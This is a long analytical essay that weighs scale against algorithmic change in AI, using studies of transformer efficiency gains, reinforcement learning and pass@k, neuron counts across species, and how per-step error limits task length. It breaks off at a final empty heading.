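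Recall and ridge regression succeed on different inputs, so they count as different algorithms, though the evidence for which one a network uses comes mostly from its outputs. The implications for language models are less clear because nobody has a good way to count the tasks in a body of text. Collecting more text usually adds more kinds of text, so a company that increased its data a hundredfold may have crossed a threshold in diversity and credited the result to scale. The country comparisons are consistent with this, since a small model given a denser supply of examples learned what a model about forty times its size had not learned from ordinary text.

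### Methods that gain more from more compute

People also change the learning algorithm itself, and researchers express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 700 units of compute to reach some loss and a new one needs 100, the gain is 7. Forecasters have often treated this gain as a constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

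They took a network with 3.6 million parameters and removed the improvements made to transformers since 2017 one at a time. A better way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, a newer activation function 1.17-fold, and a change in how the network rescales its activity 1.87-fold. These gains overlapped. Four of the improvements together would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate gains multiplied, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold, and it stayed roughly the same at every network size they tried.

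The transformer itself behaved differently. Its predecessor for text was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss that very small networks can reach, and 29 at a lower loss. A short derivation explains how a gain can grow like this. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−q for the old method and C^−p for the new one, where C is compute. The new method then matches the old one with compute proportional to C^(q/p), so

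gain ∝ C^(1 − q/p)

If p and q are equal, the gain is constant. If p is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute grows.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis based on the paper's first version, puts the transformer's efficiency gain at about 6 times for 10^15 operations and 28 times for 10^17, so the gain slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The first version also estimated the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at about 21,400 times, given the actual growth in compute. According to Forethought, the total would have been only 155 times if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that smaller gain would still have come from the transformer.

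These totals are much less certain than the measured gains. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for leading models extend the curves across roughly five further orders of magnitude of compute. The revised paper gives a total of 3,360-fold by 2023, down from 6,930 in the first version, and one sensitivity test gave values from 485 to 35,860. The first version's estimate of only about 20-fold progress at 10^18 operations conflicts with Forethought's 155 and is hard to reconcile with the paper's own finding of a 26-fold gain from the transformer alone at a smaller scale. Earlier estimates of the transformer's contribution also differ. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a median of 7.2-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but Gundlach and colleagues cite the same research for a figure of 60.

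The direction of the result is more secure than its size, and it makes "scale or method?" a badly posed question. The transformer's benefit grows from modest to enormous as a developer's compute increases, so the share of progress credited to the method depends on the amount of compute considered. It also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on each token. If that design has a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers, the series shows no growth in efficiency relative to them, but growth of 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs.

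Forethought doubts that the gain is a constant twofold, citing one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In contrast, it also describes how filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but, in one paper, hurt when there was enough compute. A small experiment can therefore make a method look either better or worse than it would at larger scale.

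Compute-equivalent gain is a measure of loss, so it can't show that transformers learn different algorithms from LSTMs. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which fits Cannell's view that the networks of 2015 mainly lacked the flexible routing that transformers supplied. Scale didn't supply that routing by itself, because people had to invent the transformer first. LSTMs also improve with scale, but more slowly, and at 2023 levels of compute an LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute to match a transformer.

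Since then, data may have contributed more than changes to the learning algorithm. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that moving from the web pages of GPT-2's era to a modern, heavily filtered collection made a larger difference than moving from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that what is called "algorithmic progress" may be mostly better data. The sources disagree about how much data contributed. Gundlach and colleagues put its contribution at no more than about threefold, though they ran no experiments on data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* interprets the same evidence as one very large change, the transformer, plus perhaps another tenfold gain from the learning algorithm since 2018. If that is roughly right, Cannell's claim that no deep secret remained has held up well for pretraining,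 but the claim about scale alone has held up less well because better data is not scale in the strict sense.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The model writes several solutions to a problem without being shown how to solve it, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely.

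The model therefore learns only from the successes it happens to produce. If it makes eight attempts at each problem and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 per cent of these groups of eight will contain a success. If it succeeds once in twenty, 34 per cent will. A larger model usually starts with a higher success rate, so the same method gives it more successes to learn from. Forethought expects the benefit of reinforcement learning to grow with scale partly for this reason, but calls this deeply uncertain and knows of no study that has measured the gain at different amounts of compute.

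Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning creates no new reasoning and only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

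An invented example with two problems shows why k matters:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but it has lost a problem that the original could sometimes solve.

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the originals on mathematics, programming and visual problems, mostly using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In the team's own training run, the share of training problems solved in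 one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The programming results were similar, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The trained model's solutions were also not improbable under the original model, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

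Different training data can let a model solve a wider range of problems without making it larger. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It outperformed the original model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tried, whereas a version trained with reinforcement learning did not. The original model's size evidently hadn't prevented it from solving the extra problems.

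### Replies to Yue

The replies mostly keep pass@k as the measure and change the problems or the training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a family of artificial puzzles on which a 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. Training can't easily have achieved this by making existing successes more frequent, since the model had no complete successes to begin with. But it might have met some of a puzzle's requirements before training, which would have given the staged training something to build on.

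*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports both patterns in the same models. On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew. On logic puzzles of a kind probably rare in pretraining text, the trained models solved problems the originals did not, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. The paper also warns that pass@k depends on settings such as how randomly the model picks its tokens.

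*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models that use tools, varying both the number of attempts and the rounds of interaction allowed in each. The trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts, the reverse of Yue's result. The paper presents this as a real expansion of what the model can do. But by its account, training shifts the model towards the existing strategies that more often lead to a right answer, and mainly improves how the model uses the information it finds. That sounds close to what Yue and colleagues mean by reliability.

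On the other side, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its test of a 14-billion-parameter model decisive. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, as some competition sets do, the fall is one problem. This is very weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with Yue's much larger study.

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Models already get a lot of practice at mathematics in pretraining, and short runs of reinforcement learning mainly make them more reliable at what they can already do. When problems are unfamiliar or take many rounds of interaction, reinforcement learning can enable a model to find solutions that the original model almost never produced.

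But a model can start solving problems it used to fail at pass@k without learning any new step. Exact-match scores can jump for the same reason while accuracy per token rises steadily. If a solution takes fifteen steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in 70 million attempts, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem on the first attempt 46 per cent of the time.

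Pass@256 can also miss a new procedure. A model that solved problems by trying cases might learn a general method for them, and its pass@256 would be 100 per cent both before and after training. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the steps inside the models before and after training, or test them on inputs where the old and new procedures give different answers. The studies on both sides rely mainly on the models' answers and written solutions.

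### Proofs and the frontier

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Their training data contained no proofs of these conjectures to recall, so the arguments were new, at least as a whole. But the results don't show that scale was responsible, because the systems combined large networks with reinforcement learning and long computation on each problem.

Reinforcement learning can apparently make a large difference without a larger network. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from the later stages of training. This is outside analysts' judgement, but it is consistent with the similar pretraining loss of GPT-4o and o3. The compute for those later stages grew a great deal, which is scaling in one sense, but of a method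 that the language models of 2023 had hardly used.

Long computation also makes a published proof weak evidence of how reliably the underlying network reasons, because a system that can check its own proofs needs to succeed only once. If one attempt in 10,000 works, 30,000 attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of a proof. The published proof shows what the system can do with all the compute it was given. To isolate the effect of size, a company would have to train small and large networks on the same data, give them the same reinforcement learning, and let them use the same compute on each problem. Even then, the larger network might do better only because it started with more successes to learn from.

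Ruthenis predicted in 2023 that language models would not develop agency even at a thousand times their size under the training setup of the day. His prediction remains untested, because developers changed the setup and nobody has trained a model that large under the old one. Cannell expected that the missing components for planning and search would be neither deep nor hard to find. Nine months after the exchange, OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length, and the core of the method is a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Cannell was closer to the truth about how hard the next step would be.

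Ruthenis and Cannell could still disagree about what the new systems have learned. Ruthenis expects a jump when a system acquires the algorithm for general intelligence, but Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, though faster than before. Ruthenis could say that the jump has yet to come, and that mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of training because a program can check every step. Cannell could answer that there was never any reason to expect a jump, because a general learner improves at whatever it has the data and compute to practise.

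## What do animal and human brains show?

Cannell based his view of scale on brains, before large language models existed to test it. He holds that a mouse brain has all the core parts of a human brain at a much smaller scale, and that the human brain has no significant architectural advance over those of its primate ancestors. If he is right, evolution enlarged one design about a thousandfold, from roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse to 86 billion in a person.

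In another discussion on LessWrong, he estimated that a human brain gets perhaps ten times the effective training compute of a chimpanzee's. He attributed a factor of 3 to its size and a factor of 2 to slower maturation, which gives the higher regions longer to learn. Together these make 6, so the "bit" he added for changes in architecture must be a factor of about 1.7. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that no change in architecture is worth mentioning, though the estimate is so rough that the remainder may be only rounding.

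He thinks the extra compute mattered less than the extra data. He estimates that a chimpanzee learns from about 10⁸ seconds of experience (3 years) and a human from about 10⁹ (32 years). The chimpanzee figure is too low, since chimpanzees often live past 30, but his argument hardly depends on it. People pass on what they learn through language, so the data available to one brain grows with the number of people who have lived. Even if that data grows much more slowly than the population, a human is in a very different position from a learner limited to the experience of its own lifetime.

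Cannell describes brain size and culture as a feedback loop. Once there was a culture to learn from, larger brains became more useful, so evolution favoured them. He also expects brains bigger than ours to acquire new skills and mental programs, but he attributes most of the human advantage to a change in the data humans learn from.

### Counting neurons

Until about 2005 nobody had a reliable way to count the neurons in a whole brain, and most comparisons used brain size instead. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method that turns brain tissue into a uniform liquid in which researchers can count the cells. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that brain mass grows with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals:

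rodents: mass ∝ neurons^1.55

primates: mass ∝ neurons^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. A primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would be expected to have 93 billion neurons, and a rodent brain of that weight only 12 billion. The human brain has 86 billion.

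Brain size is therefore a poor guide to the number of neurons in the cortex, the region that people most often associate with intelligence:

| | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Capybara | 75 g | 0.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 6–7 billion |
| Gorilla | about 500 g | 9 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,600 g | 5.6 billion |

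The ape figures come from Herculano-Houzel's later work, as reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. In 2016 Christine Collins and colleagues counted about 3.7 billion neurons in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's cortex. That implies about 7.4 billion for both hemispheres, a little above Herculano-Houzel's estimate. A human cortex therefore has slightly more than twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

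The elephant shows why the location of neurons matters. In 2009, Herculano-Houzel predicted that an elephant brain would have 23 billion neurons by the rodent rule or 241 billion by the primate rule, and she guessed that the true number would be closer to the rodent figure. In 2014, she and her colleagues counted the neurons of an African elephant and found 257 billion, three times as many as in a human. But nearly 98 per cent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons.

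Neuron counts do not rank every species as people would expect. Also in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex. Humans have 21 to 26 billion by the same method, which samples thin slices of tissue under a microscope. If the whale estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be all that matters. Cannell could reply that a whale has no hands and little around it to build with, as he has said of cetaceans in general.

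The human brain also departs from the primate rule in one respect. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons in the cortex of a 1.5-kilogram brain, but the human cortex has only 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectation, which understates the gap. The shortfall counts against the idea that humans owe their abilities to a cortex with unusually many neurons for the brain's size.

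Her results support Cannell's claim that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, but they give weaker support to his larger claim that architecture hardly matters. The primate way of building a brain is itself a better design, and its value depends on size. According to the two formulas, the primate advantage in neurons at equal brain mass roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in mass. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM similarly grows with compute. Cannell allows for this when he says primates have settings better suited to large brains.

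### Do larger brains use different procedures?

These counts don't show what the neurons compute, but behavioural tests offer some indirect evidence. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder and was then given a transparent one. It still had to go round to the end, although it could now see the food straight in front of it. Reaching directly for visible food is a good heuristic that fails when a barrier is in the way, like the straight-line distances that the shallow networks used in the robot mazes.

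Species with larger brains generally did better. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to ravens and two other members of the crow family, which did about as well as great apes. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but the region that corresponds to the cortex has about 1.2 billion neurons, slightly more than a capuchin monkey's cortex. This region lacks the layers of a mammal's cortex. The result fits Cannell's view that several lineages reached similar abilities by different routes once they had enough neurons.

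The cylinder result is weaker evidence that larger brains learn new algorithms. An animal that bumps into the cylinder may know the way round but fail to suppress the urge to reach. The larger brain would then be running the same procedure more reliably. Herculano-Houzel suspects that humans have no unique ability and differ from other animals in the extent and combination of their abilities. She also speculates that the benefit of extra neurons might grow exponentially or pass thresholds.

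### What changed besides size?

According to Neuroscience News, the prefrontal region, which is important for planning and abstract thought, takes up the same share of the cortex in humans as in other primates and contains the same share of the neurons. This is evidence against the popular idea that an unusually large prefrontal region is a human innovation.

The connections between regions did change. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to trace the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links areas involved in language. It extends much further into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. The timing of development changed too. In 2012 Xiling Liu and colleagues found that, in the prefrontal cortex, the activity of genes involved in forming synapses, the connections between neurons, peaks within the first year of life in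 chimpanzees but at about age five in humans.

Individual human neurons may also differ from those of other mammals. In 2021 Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured one type of large cortical neuron in ten mammals. In nine species, the density of the channels that carry electrical current followed a common rule. Human neurons had far fewer channels than the rule predicted, which may save energy. Nobody knows whether this affects thought, but it is an exception to the view that human brains just have more of the ordinary primate parts.

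Several genes found only in humans affect the growth of the cortex. One of them, *ARHGAP11B*, increases the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. When Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, the cortex grew larger and more folded. The *NOTCH2NL* genes delay the point at which such cells stop multiplying and turn into neurons, so the cortex ends up with more neurons. In neural network terms, these genes mainly change scale.

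*SRGAP2C* is harder to classify because it has several effects. It slows the maturation of synapses and increases their number. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that mice with this gene had more connections between cortical areas and were better at learning to tell sensations apart. Adding synapses to each neuron resembles adding parameters, slower maturation resembles a change in the training schedule, and a different pattern of connections is a change in architecture.

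The known genes tend to support Cannell's view, since their best-understood effects are on the number of cells. But this is partly because researchers looked for genes that enlarge the cortex. A gene that subtly changed how neurons learn would be much harder to find.

### Human glia in mouse brains

The commenter who predicted sub-linear growth in the 2023 exchange cited an experiment as evidence that size isn't all that matters. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitor cells, which can develop into several kinds of support cell, into the brains of newborn mice whose weak immune systems did not reject them. Many of the cells became astrocytes, star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses and influence how signals pass between neurons.

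Scientific American's *Human Brain Cells Make Mice Smart* reports that human astrocytes have about 20 times the volume of mouse astrocytes, and that each reaches about 2 million synapses, compared with 100,000 in rodents. The transplanted human cells kept their size and shape inside the mouse brain. Han and colleagues also found that calcium signals travelled three times as fast through the human astrocytes as through mouse ones, and that repeated stimulation strengthened the synapses around the human cells more and for longer, according to *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* (Davila, Thibault and colleagues, 2013).

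The mice also did better on tests of learning to fear a shock, finding the way out of a maze and remembering where an object had been. *Clever glia* (Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir, 2013) notes that they outperformed both ordinary mice and mice given glia from other mice. The second comparison makes it unlikely that the surgery or the extra cells alone explain the improvement. Han and colleagues also identified part of the mechanism. The human cells released more TNF-alpha, a signalling molecule, and Scientific American reports that drugs against it removed the advantage in learning.

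Cannell said he would not have predicted this result. He still doubted that the mice were smarter in general, because the researchers could have picked favourable tests, even unintentionally. He accepted that the mice probably learned some important tasks faster, and suggested that the human cells raised the learning rate. But he thought the cells seemed to use more energy. The change might then be worth the extra energy in a large human brain but not in a mouse brain, which would explain why mice never evolved it.

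His first doubt is reasonable, since all three tests rely heavily on memory and on the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. His point about energy has less support, and he gave no figure for it. In 2011 Herculano-Houzel compared six species of rodents and primates and found that energy use per neuron hardly varied. Her later article, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), argues that the human brain uses about as much energy as its number of neurons would predict. If human glia used a lot of energy, humans should use noticeably more energy per neuron than mice do. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure how much energy human glia use in a mouse.

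Davila and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether the astrocytes alone caused the improvement. Some transplanted cells never matured, and these might have contributed.

Later studies have used the same technique, according to the review *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* (2022), but that does not mean they repeated the learning tests. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022), Jäntti, Oksanen and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitors grown from stem cells. Their main experiment compared cells carrying an Alzheimer's mutation with otherwise identical healthy cells. At 16 months, mice with the mutant cells had better spatial memory.

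That experiment doesn't show whether human glia improve on mouse glia, because every mouse in it had human cells. Jäntti and colleagues compared a second group with mice that had received only a salt solution, but they didn't test spatial learning in that group. Females with human cells got used to a new space faster than the controls, and males more slowly. Few of the transplanted cells had become astrocytes, and in one part of the hippocampus about 80 per cent were still precursors of a different kind of glia. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Han's result.

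If Han's result is correct, it shows that a change in supporting cells can improve a learning algorithm in a mouse-sized brain. This counts against the view that size is the only difference between one mammal's brain and another's. Even then, it isn't evidence about scale, because the neurons were all the mouse's own. It also doesn't show that the mice learned a new kind of procedure, since ordinary mice can learn the same tasks more slowly.

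Some commentators suggested that astrocytes explain human intelligence better than neurons do. The neuroscientist Alfonso Araque told Scientific American that the human brain is about 300 per cent larger than that of ancestral primates but has only about 25 per cent more neurons than other primates. The 25 per cent figure conflicts with the counts in the table, where a human cortex has nearly 80 per cent more neurons than a gorilla's and more than twice as many as a chimpanzee's.

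### Why do people differ so much?

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, describes a puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*: people differ in ability much more than scaling laws predict. In neural networks, a large change in size produces only a modest change in loss. Human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two, so people should differ very little in ability. Yet some people make major discoveries and others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

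Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent among people of the same sex, so someone three standard deviations above the average has about 1.9 times the brain volume of someone three below. If synapses worked like a language model's parameters and their number grew in proportion to brain volume, the parameter term of the scaling law, with an exponent of 0.34, would be 19 per cent lower for the larger brain. The same calculation for a human and a chimpanzee, based on their numbers of cortical neurons, gives a reduction of only 26 per cent. Either the formula does not apply to brains or small differences in loss can have enormous consequences.

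Brain volume weakly predicts IQ scores. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, which means volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. Families differ in wealth and health, which could affect both brain size and scores, so comparing siblings is a better test of cause. Herculano-Houzel cites a small study that found no significant correlation within families. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues ran a much larger study and found a within-family correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error.

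Brain size can have a large effect on IQ even if the two are only weakly correlated. With a correlation of 0.24, a brain 10 per cent larger goes with an IQ about 3.6 points higher on average. Doubling a brain takes a little over seven such increases, so it would add about 26 points if the trend continued. The correlation is low because people's brains differ so little in size that other factors account for most of the variation in IQ. The extrapolation is unreliable, however. Herculano-Houzel warns that a relationship between species need not hold between members of one species, and her preliminary data on rats showed no link between an animal's brain size and its number of neurons.

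Millidge considers four explanations for the large differences between people. One is that the differences reflect how we measure ability. Test designers drop questions that everyone or nobody can answer, which leaves those that separate people. An IQ score only measures how far someone is from the average, so 140 does not mean twice the ability of 70. Millidge thinks this explains only part of the differences, because people really do differ in whether they can advance science.

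Another plausible explanation is that humans are at a point where a small fall in loss makes many more tasks possible. Some language models gained ability while their loss barely changed, but they are poor evidence for this explanation because most of their gains came from reinforcement learning.

A third possibility is that some people's neural signals are noisier than others', whatever the size of their brains. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, which may add to this noise. Noise would do little harm to tasks that the brain completes in one quick pass, such as recognising a face, but its effects would accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, just as small errors per token spoil a language model's long answers. This would also explain why people with high IQs tend to react faster, since noisier signals take longer to interpret reliably. On this view, two people can use the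 same learned algorithm with very different results.

The fourth explanation is that some people have a better architecture, which changes the scaling law. Millidge finds this unlikely because large differences in architecture should be visible in brain scans and should sort people into distinct groups, whereas IQ varies smoothly. He favours a combination of noise and the effect of small changes in loss.

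The replies added two good possible explanations. The first is that genes can change a person's data by shaping their interests, since a child who enjoys thinking about numbers will get far more practice at it. Millidge answered that general ability exists apart from particular interests, which is true but does not rule out a large effect of practice. The second is that genes can alter settings such as how quickly synapses change. Millidge accepted this as a better explanation than architecture, because such settings can vary smoothly.

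Another commenter explained why the two kinds of comparison give such different results. Engineers can train one network at several sizes and keep everything else the same, but each human brain has slightly different settings and slightly faulty hardware. This variation averages out when researchers compare species, which also differ far more in size.

### Can anyone separate size from culture?

A few natural experiments come close to changing one factor at a time. In one, a bonobo named Kanzi grew up among people who spoke to him and used a board of symbols. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual. He carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. But the girl was just starting to learn language, and Kanzi never got much further. Human data made a large difference to what an ape could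 learn, but it didn't make up for whatever the ape's brain lacks, which could be size, design or both.

As a counterpart to this case, Cannell thinks a human brain raised by animals would produce only a smart animal. Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a milder test. Before the late 1970s, most had no shared language. When new schools brought them together, they pooled their home gestures, and younger children who joined them soon developed these into a full sign language with its own grammar. Human brains can therefore build a language within a generation without inheriting one. This suggests that they contribute more to language than a smart animal's brain does, although the children needed each other and grew up among people who already had a culture.

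The long-term record is just as mixed. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and people with modern-sized brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so size alone evidently did not produce civilisation. Cannell's account of culture explains the delay well, since knowledge takes time to accumulate. But we would see the same slow accumulation whether the brain had first been enlarged or redesigned.

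Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, but also in the brain's connections, the length of childhood and the data the brain learns from. No experiment can vary one of these while holding the other three fixed, whereas researchers can train neural networks of several sizes on the same text. Brains are good evidence that a primate design needed fairly modest changes to support human thought once culture supplied the data, but they can't show that enlargement alone would have been enough. They also don't refute Ruthenis, because a modest change in size or wiring might let a brain learn an algorithm it could not learn before. To find out, researchers would have to compare the steps that human and ape brains follow on the same problem, and they cannot yet trace those steps in either.

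## What would follow if quality grows sub-linearly?

The commenter who forecast sub-linear growth in 2023 expected it to continue for a while, but did not say what it would lead to. The forecast does not imply that progress will soon stop, because sub-linear growth need not level off. Each further doubling of quality may only take more resources.

Sub-linear growth does not imply a limit near human ability either. The irreducible loss is a lower bound, but it does not depend on how clever people are. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text and found them worse than even small language models. Networks therefore passed people at this task while they were still bad at most others.

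New algorithms can also keep appearing while returns shrink, as the quantization model allows.

### Small gains and long tasks

Suppose a task takes many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to work out the longest task that the model completes half the time:

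length = ln 0.5 / ln p

With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the length is about 69 steps. With 99.9 per cent it is about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. The table gives the per-step accuracy needed for each doubling of length.

| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy needed per step | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
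| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Someone who tested the model only on single steps would think progress had almost stopped, even though its range on whole tasks was doubling every time.

When errors are rare, the length of task a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. If the error rate falls as compute^−γ, this length grows as compute^γ, which is sub-linear in compute when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, for instance, doubling the length takes four times the compute. But if compute grows exponentially over time, so does the length. With the same γ, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the length doubles every 11 months. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth in task length as exponential, which is true over time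 but not in relation to compute.

A commenter called janus had made a similar argument to nostalgebraist in 2021. In janus's example, a 100-token task is almost hopeless at 90 per cent accuracy per token but usually succeeds at 99.9 per cent. Nostalgebraist had not considered this, and asked why machine-written text still improves smoothly when writing also takes many steps. He answered that an odd word seldom ruins a text, and that even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. The argument therefore matters only when extra scale moves a model's accuracy through the range where success at the task goes from almost impossible to likely. Nostalgebraist added that this must happen at some point for any task with many steps. He also suggested that it might explain the sudden improvement in arithmetic, if a model works through the steps of a sum in successive layers.

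### A test with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

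All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. By the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, the largest Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit did not seem to shrink with size. However, two families with three or four sizes each are too few to establish a law.

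This looks like de-noising, because nearly all the models could already do a single step. Larger ones completed longer tasks, and there is no sign that they needed a new procedure. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain several copies of the same circuit, whose errors partly cancel, but nobody has examined the circuits. The researchers tried to imitate this cancellation by combining many answers from one model, but did not get the same gain.

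The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models did worse when the record contained more errors, perhaps because they are trained to continue text in the way it began. This problem persisted even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning that taught Qwen3 models to reason before answering removed it.

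### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula for task length assumes that errors are independent and that each one is fatal. Neither is true of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied about 2,500 agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. In software engineering, 3.0 per cent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 per cent of those that followed a wrong one.

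This makes it harder for an agent to recover after a mistake, but it doesn't make a run without mistakes less likely. At those two rates, about 4.8 per cent of all steps are wrong in the long run. Because the errors come in clusters, an agent has an even chance of completing about 23 steps without one, compared with 14 if they were spread evenly. Agents still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs that contained a mistake.

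The formula also treats every step alike. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The original fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run, and most of these faults were bad decisions or invented facts. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the failure but rarely acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and because all of them had failed, the study can't show how often agents fail. The results suggest that a long task may depend more on a few early decisions than on hundreds of equally risky steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, also describes failures that cluster at one stage of a run.

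The 69 and 693 steps are therefore a baseline, and dependent errors and recovery can make the true numbers higher or lower. Either way, a model that makes a tenth as many serious mistakes can usually complete many more steps, even if its score on single steps hardly changes.

### What the measurements of task length show

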